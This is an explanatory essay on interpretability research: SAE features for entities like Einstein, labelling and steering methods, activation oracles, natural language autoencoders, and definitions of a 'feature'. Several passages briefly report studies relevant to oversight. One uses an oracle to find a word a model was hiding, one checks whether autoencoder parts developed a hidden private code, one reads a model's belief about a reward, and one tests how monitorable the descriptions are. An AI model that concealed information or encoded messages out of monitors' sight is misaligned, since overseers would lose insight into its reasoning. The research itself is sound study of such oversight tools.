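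The grid can also override stereotypes. In texts that described a female CEO and a male nurse, the number at the word "female" identified the CEO about 94% of the time.

These numbers depend on the order in which the text mentions people, so Einstein would be person 2 if the sentence about Curie came first. The model can therefore use the same direction for Einstein in every text and separately record which facts in each text belong to him.

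This evidence comes from synthetic texts, and earlier studies suggest that models use several binding mechanisms at once. Dai and colleagues also didn't test reversals like the one with Einstein and Bohr, or determine how the model assigns numbers when someone's role changes partway through a text. If the grid extends to such reversals, the vector at "Bohr" in "Einstein praised Bohr" would contain Bohr's direction plus a grid position marking him as the person Einstein praised. We could still tell from the person directions that both men are in the text, but we would need the grid positions to tell who praised whom.

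## How can the content of a direction be read, and how reliable is the reading?

An SAE identifies the direction for Albert Einstein only by a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that SAE training rewards only reconstruction from a few active latents, so training would succeed just as well if nobody could interpret the results. Researchers must then work out what each direction represents. The simplest methods produce a short label, while the most ambitious produce whole paragraphs, which leave more room for error.

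### Labels from the most active texts

The usual method has four steps:

1. Run the model and the SAE on a large collection of text, and record how active the latent is on each token.
2. Pick out the passages where it is most active.
3. Ask a language model what these passages have in common. Its answer becomes the label.
4. Have a model predict the latent's activations on other passages from the label alone, and compare the predictions with the real values.

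OpenAI researchers automated this for the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, and Bricken and colleagues later applied it to SAE latents. Šekrst and Geld explain that the score in step 4 can't distinguish a label for what the latent represents from a label for something correlated with it. In a collection of physics articles, for example, "Albert Einstein" and "the history of relativity" might predict nearly the same activations.

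Automatic labels can also be too broad or fit many latents equally well. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" that was most active on the word "forever" in every example checked.

A label can also depend on which texts the researchers use. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and looked at the sentences that most activated a neuron or direction. Within one dataset, these sentences often shared a clear pattern, but in another dataset the same neuron or direction seemed to represent something else.

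Suppose a latent is active on anyone with a reputation for genius. Its 20 most active passages might all be about Einstein in a collection of physics articles, and all about Bobby Fischer in a collection of chess reports. The labels "Einstein" and "Bobby Fischer" would each score well on the collection they came from, though both would be too narrow. The OpenAI researchers similarly warned that a label with a good score may fail when the data change. Labelling the latent again on a very different collection would expose this kind of mistake, as would looking at passages where it is only moderately active.

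### What the label "Albert Einstein" leaves out

Even a perfect label of this kind describes only what triggers the latent. All four steps of the labelling method use the latent's activation, which depends on its encoder vector e, and none uses its decoder direction d. If we swapped d for the direction of a latent about goalkeeping, the most active passages and the label would stay the same.

In practice, training gives e and d related meanings, because a latent that detected Einstein but wrote an unrelated concept would make the reconstruction worse. But knowing that d represents Einstein doesn't tell us what later layers do with it. One latent labeled "Albert Einstein" might make physics terms more likely, while another might mainly make the model write like an encyclopedia. The effect also depends on the rest of the text. For example, Kobe Bryant's latent contributed to "Sacramento" after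 one question and to "Boston" after another.

### Neighbouring directions and output tokens

One way to interpret a latent from its decoder direction is to list the other directions in the dictionary with the highest cosine similarity to it. For the Einstein latent in GPT-2, a close neighbour was the latent for Thomas Edison, which suggests that the direction has something to do with famous scientists and inventors.

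This method relies on the neighbours' labels, which may be wrong. It can also miss directions with closely related meanings. Meng and colleagues found two latents labelled "lessons learned" and "lessons" whose directions had a cosine of only 0.09. For another related pair, "accessing information or services" and "more information", the cosine was 0.002, no more than expected from two random directions.

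The other method is the logit lens. At the end of a language model, each token has an output vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the final activation vector. The logit lens applies this last step early, to a vector from the middle of the network. For a single direction, it lists the tokens that the direction would promote if it went straight to the output.

For illustration, take the earlier toy network, where Einstein's direction is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), and suppose three tokens have these output vectors:

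| Token | Output vector | Inner product with the Einstein direction |
|---|---|---|
| relativity | (1, 0, 2) | 2 |
| violin | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| goal | (0, 2, −1) | 0 |

Adding 3 units of the Einstein direction raises the score of "relativity" by 6 and leaves the score of "goal" unchanged. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the ratio of the probability of "relativity" to that of "goal" is multiplied by e^6, or about 400.

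Unlike a label, this gives some information about effects, but the calculation skips all the later layers. If the Einstein direction works mainly by causing later layers to retrieve facts about him, its direct effect on the output could be small, and the top tokens could look meaningless. The method also produces single tokens, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) note in *Activation Oracles*, while many names and ideas take several.

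Some researchers are trying to reduce these limits. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a method that computes a direction for each candidate phrase and compares it with the activation vector. In *VASAE* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues instead train SAEs whose directions line up with the model's vocabulary, so they don't have to name every latent afterwards.

### Reading a direction from its effects

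Steering shows the direction's effect after the later layers have processed it. To read the Einstein direction by steering, we would add it to the activations while the model answers a range of ordinary prompts, then describe how the answers differ from the normal ones. If a recipe begins to mention thought experiments, the direction affects the topic, but if only the tone changes, labeling the direction with a person's name is misleading.

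The main difficulty with steering is choosing its strength. Weak steering may change nothing visible, and the effects of strong steering can be misleading. In the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, for example, strong steering made the model claim to be the bridge, although the direction doesn't normally mean "I am a bridge". The results also depend on the prompts, so we can misread a direction if we test it only on questions about physics.

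Steering and activating examples have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) compares labels for latents in the image-processing part of Google's Gemma 3. On one measure of how well a label separates inputs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, labels from steering scored 0.77, labels from the most active images scored up to 0.86, and labels from both scored up to 0.91. The combination also did best on a test with synthetic images, but it had no clear advantage on the other two measures. These are image features, so the result may not carry over to features that represent people in text.

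### Asking a language model about a vector

A more flexible approach is to put the vector inside a prompt and let a language model describe it. Patchscopes does this with an untrained copy of the model. Activation oracles are models that researchers have trained for the task. (The Entity Lens from earlier is a close relative that only writes names.)

Karvonen and colleagues build a prompt with the layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is this person's favorite food?" After the oracle's second layer, they add the vector v to the oracle's own activation vector r at each placeholder:

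new vector = r + |r| · v/|v|

The oracle then answers in ordinary language. Dividing by |v| discards the vector's length, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) also explains. If we inserted only the Einstein direction, the oracle would therefore receive the same input whether Einstein's strength was 2 or 8.

The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the tokens before or after the activations. The oracles did well on several tests that were unlike their training. In one, a model was hiding a word that appeared nowhere in its input. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

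Suppose we insert Einstein's entity vector into the oracle, a copy of the model the vector came from, and ask where he was born. If the oracle answers "Ulm", the vector may have contained the birthplace, or it may have contained only his name and the oracle may have supplied the birthplace from its own weights. The answer is correct either way, so it doesn't show where the birthplace came from.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a test that avoids this problem. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six facts such as a favourite food or sport. They then gave each model a sentence that revealed only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had been trained on the original model, before the biographies were introduced, so its own weights couldn't supply the answers. On three open models, the oracles' accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% without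 oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%.

So the oracle can read some facts from the vectors, but far fewer than the model can recall. The open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly. The oracle's limits may explain only part of this gap. In a related dataset, linear probes reached only 25%, and the models themselves did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. If the name's vector works partly as a pointer, many of the facts may not be in it yet. The researchers also warn that oracles often guess wrong and rarely express uncertainty.

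### Natural language autoencoders

A question can influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simply rewording the question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. They developed a method at Anthropic that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation vector into English text and then tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. It has two parts:

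- The *verbaliser* is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation vector in the place of one token's starting vector, and writes four or five short passages.
- The *reconstructor* is another copy, cut off after the layer that the vector came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its own vector at the last token into an estimate of the original.

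If h is the original vector and ĥ is the estimate, the loss is the average squared error:

L = average of |h − ĥ|²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − L/(average of |h − m|²)

where m is the average of all the activation vectors. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. They scale every vector to length 1, so an NLA doesn't measure overall length either.

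Training from plain copies of the model failed at first. The verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never encountered a late-layer vector in place of a token. The researchers therefore added a warm start, in which they gave Claude Opus 4.5 many short texts and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's answer from the activation vector at the text's last token, and the reconstructor to produce the vector from that answer. After this stage, the NLA typically explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance.

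The two parts then trained together, without Claude's answers. For each vector, the verbaliser wrote a description and the reconstructor estimated the vector from it. The reconstructor learned by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller squared error. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the warm start. After training, the NLAs explained 0.6–0.8 of the variance.

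The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two parts could in theory develop a private code. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction improved. To look for a hidden code in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French before reconstruction. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

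### Steering with an edited description

The researchers also tested whether a description is connected to what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was already planning its rhyme. They then took the following steps:

1. Edit the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
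2. Run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor.
3. Subtract the first result from the second to get a steering direction.
4. Add this direction to the model's activation vector at the line break.

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". It worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole vector with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although a similar replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 at another layer.

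This is decent evidence that the description captured something the model uses. However, the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the steering direction might make that word more likely regardless of what the model was planning. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description led the model to choose odd numbers more often, even though the edit introduced no number.

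Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker interpretation, in which the edit adds the content "even numbers are penalized" and the model responds as it would to the same words in a prompt. The state could then represent the instructions or be a tendency towards certain outputs, and the experiment can't distinguish either of these from a belief.

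### False details in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false details, or confabulations. For one text about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, the description might list a particular king, Jungjong, as named in the text when it mentions only the dynasty. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives another example from the couplet, where the description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the input.

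Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more reliable. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important with another method.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. In one Qwen example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead. Errors like this are a serious problem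 for anyone trying to identify which person a vector represents.

Some of the 76–93% of claims counted as confabulations may be true of the model. For example, a claim that the model plans to write "rabbit" has no support in the first line of the couplet, so it might count as a confabulation even if it is true.

The same descriptions were also informative enough that another model, seeing only the description, could pick the text's real continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, the descriptions became more useful as reconstruction improved, but unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. Differences in the models or in how claims were judged may explain the disagreement, but neither study found that better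 reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make each sentence true

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies a vector, which doesn't require the description to be correct. For example, the description "The text names King Jungjong" may be false and still indicate that the vector comes from a text about Korean history. If the verbaliser often outputs Jungjong's name for such texts, the reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a sign of the topic.

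*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which a scoring system had to pick the activation vector that matched a description from 40 candidates. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% of the time after one claim in each was made false. Random guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time.

The reward can strongly favour the right topic while hardly penalising a wrong name, partly because of the geometry. A reconstruction already has some error, and changing one claim moves the reconstruction a short distance, nearly at right angles to that error. If the existing error has length 1 and a false claim moves the reconstruction by 0.1 at exactly a right angle, then by Pythagoras the new error is √(1 + 0.01), or about 1.005, an increase of only half a percent. In the experiment, one false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction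 and the true vector by 0.06°, while substituting a description of a different vector increased it by 23.86°.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the effect was weak and the results were too noisy to check individual claims.

True information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely vectors of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but right and left still average to zero. The best possible reconstruction is therefore no better than it would be without the description, and the verbaliser gets no reward for it. They propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for narrowing down the possible vectors even if their average stays the same. They report that it kept most of the gains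 in usefulness on three models while limiting the growth of confabulation.

An independent robustness study instead changed the warm start, training an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B with deliberately false summaries written by Claude for the first stage. Over 99% of the finished NLA's claims were implausible, yet it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from honest summaries. With honest summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the later training. The study used a small model and little training data, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims. But the result shows that an NLA can get a high reconstruction score even when its descriptions are almost entirely false. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, which helps reconstruction a great deal.

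### From whole vectors to single directions

NLAs are trained on whole activation vectors. Einstein's entity vector is therefore a suitable input, but the resulting description would also cover the sentence, the type of document and the words likely to come next, without showing which parts came from Einstein's direction. The direction alone is an unusual input, because a model never produces a vector that represents only Einstein.

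In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) used Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, to give SAE directions to Anthropic's verbaliser for Gemma 3 27B. They got passable descriptions for some of them, but they call the experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why it sometimes works.

They also tried the reverse, giving a latent's label to the reconstructor and comparing its output with the latent's direction. The scores were almost always very bad. This isn't surprising, since the reconstructor learned to produce whole activation vectors. If a vector of length 20 contains 8 units of the Einstein direction and the rest of it is at right angles to that direction, its cosine with the direction is 8/20 = 0.4. Even a perfect reconstruction of the vector would therefore get a low score.

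SAEVerbalizer, by contrast, is trained on single directions. Meng and colleagues add a latent's decoder direction to the activation vectors at several tokens of a fixed prompt, and train the later layers to output the latent's label. Their best version, also based on Gemma 3 27B, was trained on 48,000 labelled latents. On latents not used in training, its labels agreed with the existing ones in 52% and 56% of cases in two broad samples, and in 81% of cases in a smaller sample of low-numbered latents. Without this training, the same model's labels agreed in less than 3% of cases.

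When the researchers added the direction for "love and enthusiasm" to the one for "coffee and its contexts", the trained model described the sum as "love of coffee". This suggests that it can read some of the meaning from the direction itself. Karvonen and colleagues had mixed results when they added SAE latents to their oracles' training, so success may depend on the details of the method.

However, SAEVerbalizer was trained on labels derived from the texts that most activate each latent, and the researchers tested how well its output agreed with labels of the same kind. If it wrote "Albert Einstein" for the Einstein direction, we would have a quick prediction of what activates the latent, but we would still need steering to find out what the direction does.

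## What should count as a feature?

Even if every method of reading the latent indicates that it represents Albert Einstein, researchers who call it "the Einstein feature" would mean different things. Some would mean a property of the text, others a direction inside the model, and others an entry in an SAE's dictionary.

### The definitions in use

Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, based for example on whether the text is a question or is about dogs. They add that "features can exist independently of any language model". By this definition, being about Einstein was a feature of texts before anyone trained a language model.

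Elhage and colleagues considered a similar definition, in which any function of the input is a feature, but found it too broad. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of the two, yet all three are functions of the input. They also considered limiting features to "human understandable" concepts, but a network may detect something real that nobody understands yet. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold and might rely on a chemical structure that is new to us.

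"Toy Models of Superposition" uses a working definition of a feature as a property that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". The paper acknowledges that this is slightly circular and warns against settling on any definition too early. The definition is also hard to test, because a network that lacks such a neuron might just be too small.

Other definitions place the feature inside the model or the SAE:

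- **A direction.** *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions "in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts".
- **A subspace.** For Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a feature is "simply a subspace", which can be a line, a plane or something larger. Whether it means anything is a separate question that needs its own evidence.
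- **A dictionary entry.** *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for "a unit in a high-dimensional layer in the SAE". Joshi and colleagues call this kind of usage the dominant one today.
- **Something the model uses.** Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to," a concept. They leave its exact shape open.
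- **A smallest unit.** In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), features are the fundamental units of a network's representations and "cannot be further disentangled into simpler, distinct factors".

Lee and colleagues use the word most broadly in their survey, defining a feature as "any concept or relation in an input that prior work seeks to measure" inside a model, or to change by intervening there. This suits a survey of a fast-growing literature, in which they counted 5 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. But under this definition, whether something counts as a feature depends on what researchers happen to have looked for.

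*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to researchers using "feature" for two things that philosophers distinguish, the vehicle of a representation and its content. In a photograph of Einstein, the vehicle is the pattern of ink and the content is Einstein. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) avoids the problem by defining three terms: a feature is a pattern in the input, a feature vector is the direction that encodes it, and a feature activation is how strongly it is present.

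### The Einstein direction under each definition

Assume that a model has one direction for Einstein and another for physicists. The verdicts are then as follows:

| A feature is | Einstein direction | Physicist direction | Can both count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function of the input | No, but being about Einstein is a feature | No, but being about a physicist is | Yes, as properties of a text |
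| An interpretable property of the input | No, but being about Einstein is a feature | No, but being about a physicist is | Yes, as properties of a text |
| A property that gets its own neuron in a large enough network | No, but being about Einstein may be | No, but being about a physicist may be | Yes, as properties of a text |
| A concept that researchers try to measure or change in a model | No, but Einstein is | No, but "physicist" is | Yes, as concepts |
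| A direction or subspace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An entry in a dictionary | Yes, if the SAE found it | Yes, if the SAE found it | Yes |
| A structure that predicts a concept and affects the output | Probably | Probably | Yes, if each has its own effects |
| A unit with no simpler parts | Only if it has no parts | Only if it has no parts | Only if neither is part of the other |

The "probably" for Einstein rests on an analogy with the ablation of Kobe Bryant's latent. Nobody has published the same test for Einstein.

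The last row is the only one in which the two directions cannot both be features. If the Einstein direction is a mixture of shared attributes and a remainder specific to him, "physicist" and the remainder could each be a feature, but the direction as a whole could not.

Retraining an SAE from a different random seed may change a large share of its dictionary. Under the dictionary definition, this would change the model's features even though the model stays the same. The bare subspace definition counts even the direction halfway between Einstein and goalkeeping as a feature, although that direction may mean nothing.

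Absorption creates a subtler conflict between definitions of a feature. If the physicist latent stays off on texts about Einstein, the dictionary shows no physicist feature there. But the Einstein latent's contribution includes a physicist component, which a later neuron that reads along the physicist direction still picks up. The physicist feature is therefore active if features are defined as whatever the model uses.

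### Information carried and information used

Philosophers have long argued about when a state inside a system represents something, and some have applied the question to neural networks. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the answers from several fields into three levels. At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use it. They don't rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

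Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the first level with mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z given R)

Here R is the internal state, z is the property and H is the average uncertainty in bits. The earlier latent was active on 500 of the 1,000 passages about Einstein in a collection of a million, and on no other passages. The uncertainty about whether a random passage is about Einstein is 0.0114 bits. Knowing whether the latent is active reduces this to 0.0062 bits on average, so the latent provides 0.0052 bits of information, nearly half of the initial uncertainty.

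The first level is too broad. The same latent also carries information about relativity, Princeton and encyclopedia prose, because these tend to occur with Einstein, so by that standard it represents them all.

If we judge what a brain region or a latent represents by information alone, it can never misrepresent anything. Baker and colleagues give the example of people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain region responds to both faces and outlets, then by this standard it correctly represents "a face or an outlet". Similarly, a latent that is strongly active on text about Einstein and on a passage about Niels Bohr would correctly represent "Einstein or Bohr". We can call its activation on the Bohr passage a mistake only if we have some view of what the latent is for.

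The second level also considers the format of the information. The signals leaving the eye contain information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes much more processing. A linear probe tests for a format that is easier to read. If the probe succeeds, later layers *could* pick up the information in one step. For language models, Baker and colleagues say that the third level requires showing that changes to the state affect the output predictably.

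Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into three criteria for representation in language-processing networks: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to networks that carry out an algorithm. A network that follows the algorithm imperfectly might treat two different inputs as the same, and it is then natural to say that it misrepresents them. The paper adds that the vehicles of representation are generally not single neurons, and that finding them may require rotating the activation space first. Spanning thousands of coordinates therefore doesn't disqualify the Einstein direction as a feature.

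Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. His analogy is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents only the streets, because nothing a traveller does with it is related to the ink.

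He also requires the use to fit the content. Someone who mops up spilled milk with the map is using it, but not as a map. This matters for steering because adding almost any large vector to a model's activations will change its output somehow. Evidence that the Einstein direction represents Einstein therefore has to include output changes that make sense for Einstein.

Lee and colleagues similarly separate two claims within the linear representation hypothesis: that a model forms a linear representation of a feature, and that it uses that representation to produce its output. They propose that researchers say which claim they are testing and how much error they will accept. Joshi and colleagues go further and distinguish three kinds of evidence: correlations, the effects of interventions in general, and what would have happened on one particular input.

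Joshi and colleagues also cite two warnings from research on probes. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that probes can learn labels assigned at random, so high accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model encodes the property. Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that a probe's accuracy on a property is a poor guide to how much that property matters for the model's task.

To decide whether a direction is part of a model's own workings, it is better to check whether the model uses it than whether it contains information about a concept. But use can be hard to detect in practice, because models often have backup paths. If we remove the Einstein direction and the answer stays the same, the model may still have been using that direction before we removed it.

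### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) questions whether researchers could describe every mechanism in a network in terms of directions with specific functions. He calls a direction an "atom" and reserves "feature" for the concept, to avoid assuming that every direction has a neat meaning.

Smith finds two assumptions behind the idea. One is the strong linear representation hypothesis, that all or nearly all the features a network uses are directions. The other is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the model. Smith doubts both assumptions, though he considers the weak hypothesis well supported.

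His doubts about single meanings start with the notion of a simple concept. He asks whether "dog" is simple or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "dog" and "greyhound" can both be simple. He then points to variables that serve a purpose but have no outside meaning. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter matches nothing in the program's input or output, so we can understand it only by understanding the program.

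The 14 that Llama computed as a step between August and February is close to this, since it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers found it by following the calculation, and they might never have found it from a list of the texts that most activate a direction.

Smith also argues that a direction's meaning depends on its use. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The examples that most strongly activated these latents suggested a narrower meaning, so a label based on those examples would have missed what the latents did in the relative-clause circuit.

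His argument against the strong linear hypothesis comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones:

1. A system can decide what to do by consulting an explicit representation, such as a stored rule for how a knight moves in chess.
2. Something in the system must then apply the rule.
3. If applying a rule always required another explicit rule, the process would never end.
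4. So at some point the system simply behaves in the right way, with no internal statement of what it is doing. Its knowledge is tacit.
5. A network can therefore know something without having a direction for it.

Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may choose one move over another because of a very long search, even though no part of the system represents the reason. He concedes he would be surprised to find such a search inside a language model's weights.

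If Smith is right, we can't infer from what a model can say that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is missing latents. A model might name Einstein's sister without having a direction for that fact. Smith thinks such inferences are a major reason people believe SAEs have orders of magnitude more features to find.

The first four steps seem to me to hold only for some of a system's knowledge, and they don't identify which parts are tacit in any actual language model. A defender of directions can also accept these steps up to a point. On that view, directions are the variables and weights are the operations, so an operation doesn't need its own direction. The argument is a much stronger objection to Smith's main target, the hope of certifying a model as safe by checking every feature in a catalogue, and it doesn't undermine the claim that Einstein has a direction.

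In the discussion under the post, one commenter who had tested steering on many concepts doubted that current methods could distinguish a network that violates the strong hypothesis from one that obeys it with directions nobody can interpret. Smith agreed that the two ideas are separate and that testing the linear hypothesis alone is difficult. He added that the strong version seems to predict that good SAEs would converge on a true set of features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Later work by Peng and colleagues on recurring latents provides some evidence, but only for embedding models.

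Smith suggested that a structure that clearly does something in the network but is hard to describe with directions would count as evidence against the hypothesis. He considered the circle of weekdays a case against one-dimensional features. Someone asked whether feed-forward layers were already an obvious counterexample, since they are non-linear. Smith called that the most straightforward interpretation, but said the work on toy models had suggested another, in which these layers mostly operate on directions and the rest is noise. He also warned that defenders can always rescue the hypothesis by making "feature" vaguer.

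Another commenter argued that directions are to be expected because, when a layer must distinguish between two options, a boundary divides its activation space, and one direction is perpendicular to that boundary. Smith replied that the question is ultimately empirical, and that the best reason to believe in directions is the number of robust examples researchers have found. A third commenter thought Dennett was so obviously right that he shouldn't have needed to argue the point. Smith said that many philosophers of mind once found the opposite view natural, and that it still appeals to people.

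### Three positions on the right unit

One view is that there are true atomic features to find. Both the theory of atomic features and the recurrence of some latents across dictionaries support it. Its defenders have to explain why so many latents look like mixtures, as the Einstein latent did in the meta-SAE experiment, and why large dictionaries vary with the random seed. They answer that existing SAEs are too small or too sparse.

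We can test that answer by comparing separate training runs. With enough entries, and enough of them active at once, the runs should learn the same latent for physicists and the same latent for what is specific to Einstein. If they still learned different latents while reconstructing the activations equally well from equally few latents, the case for atoms would be much weaker.

Making dictionaries larger can't by itself settle what counts as a feature. Smith points out, following Leo Gao, that an SAE of unlimited width could learn one entry for every data point. He compares such an SAE to a Borges character who gives each number its own name and so misses the point of having a number system.

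How broad a feature should be depends on the task. Making a model forget a private individual requires a feature for that one person, but "physicist" would be more useful for explaining why the model associates dozens of names with the Nobel Prize. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives one reason to think there is no general answer. SAE features aren't a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so as mechanisms they are "underdetermined", meaning that the evidence fits more than one account.

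Joshi and colleagues add that what we can identify in a model depends on how we can interact with it. A magnetised iron filing can look and weigh the same as an unmagnetised one, but we can tell them apart with a magnet. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data will separate them. The same would be true of Einstein and "physicist" if the two always appeared in fixed proportions.

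People who hold this view must explain why the same latents appear in dictionaries of different sizes, even though nobody chose them for a task. They could reply that every SAE has the same task, sparse reconstruction, so we should expect different SAEs to learn similar latents. A single dictionary that matched or beat purpose-built ones at forgetting, explaining and steering would be evidence against their view. The view is also testable only if researchers apply it with some discipline. Joshi and colleagues warn that pragmatism can become "an excuse for vagueness" if researchers claim success on easy measures and ignore whether their results generalise.

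**Directions are the wrong unit.** The milder version of this view is that features should be subspaces instead. The main evidence is that weekdays and colours seem to need more than one dimension. The view also fits the success of single directions, since a direction spans a one-dimensional subspace. It is harder to say which subspaces count as features, because the entire activation space is also a subspace. The reducibility test that Engels and colleagues applied to the weekday circle would help.

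This version would be less convincing if models turned out to use single directions within the larger subspaces, as Llama partly seems to for weekdays.

The more radical version starts from mechanisms, the sets of weights that together carry out a step of the computation. Smith suggests that circuits might come first, and that features are sometimes only "a residue of underlying tacit computation". In his example, finding a direction for Arabic doesn't tell us whether the model recognises the language by its alphabet or its grammar. Similarly, finding the Einstein direction doesn't tell us how a model works out that "the patent clerk in Bern" is him.

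But anyone who favours mechanisms must explain why removing a single latent for Kobe Bryant, without changing any weights, changed the answer to an ordinary question. The natural reply is that mechanisms pass their results to one another along directions, but that makes directions a large part of the explanation. If researchers could fully account for many behaviours with directions and the connections between them, there would be little reason to prefer mechanisms. It is also hard to show that a mechanism is unique. Joshi and colleagues note that a circuit identified on one set of prompts can fail on another, and that changing a model's behaviour by ablating a circuit doesn't show that the behaviour arises only there.
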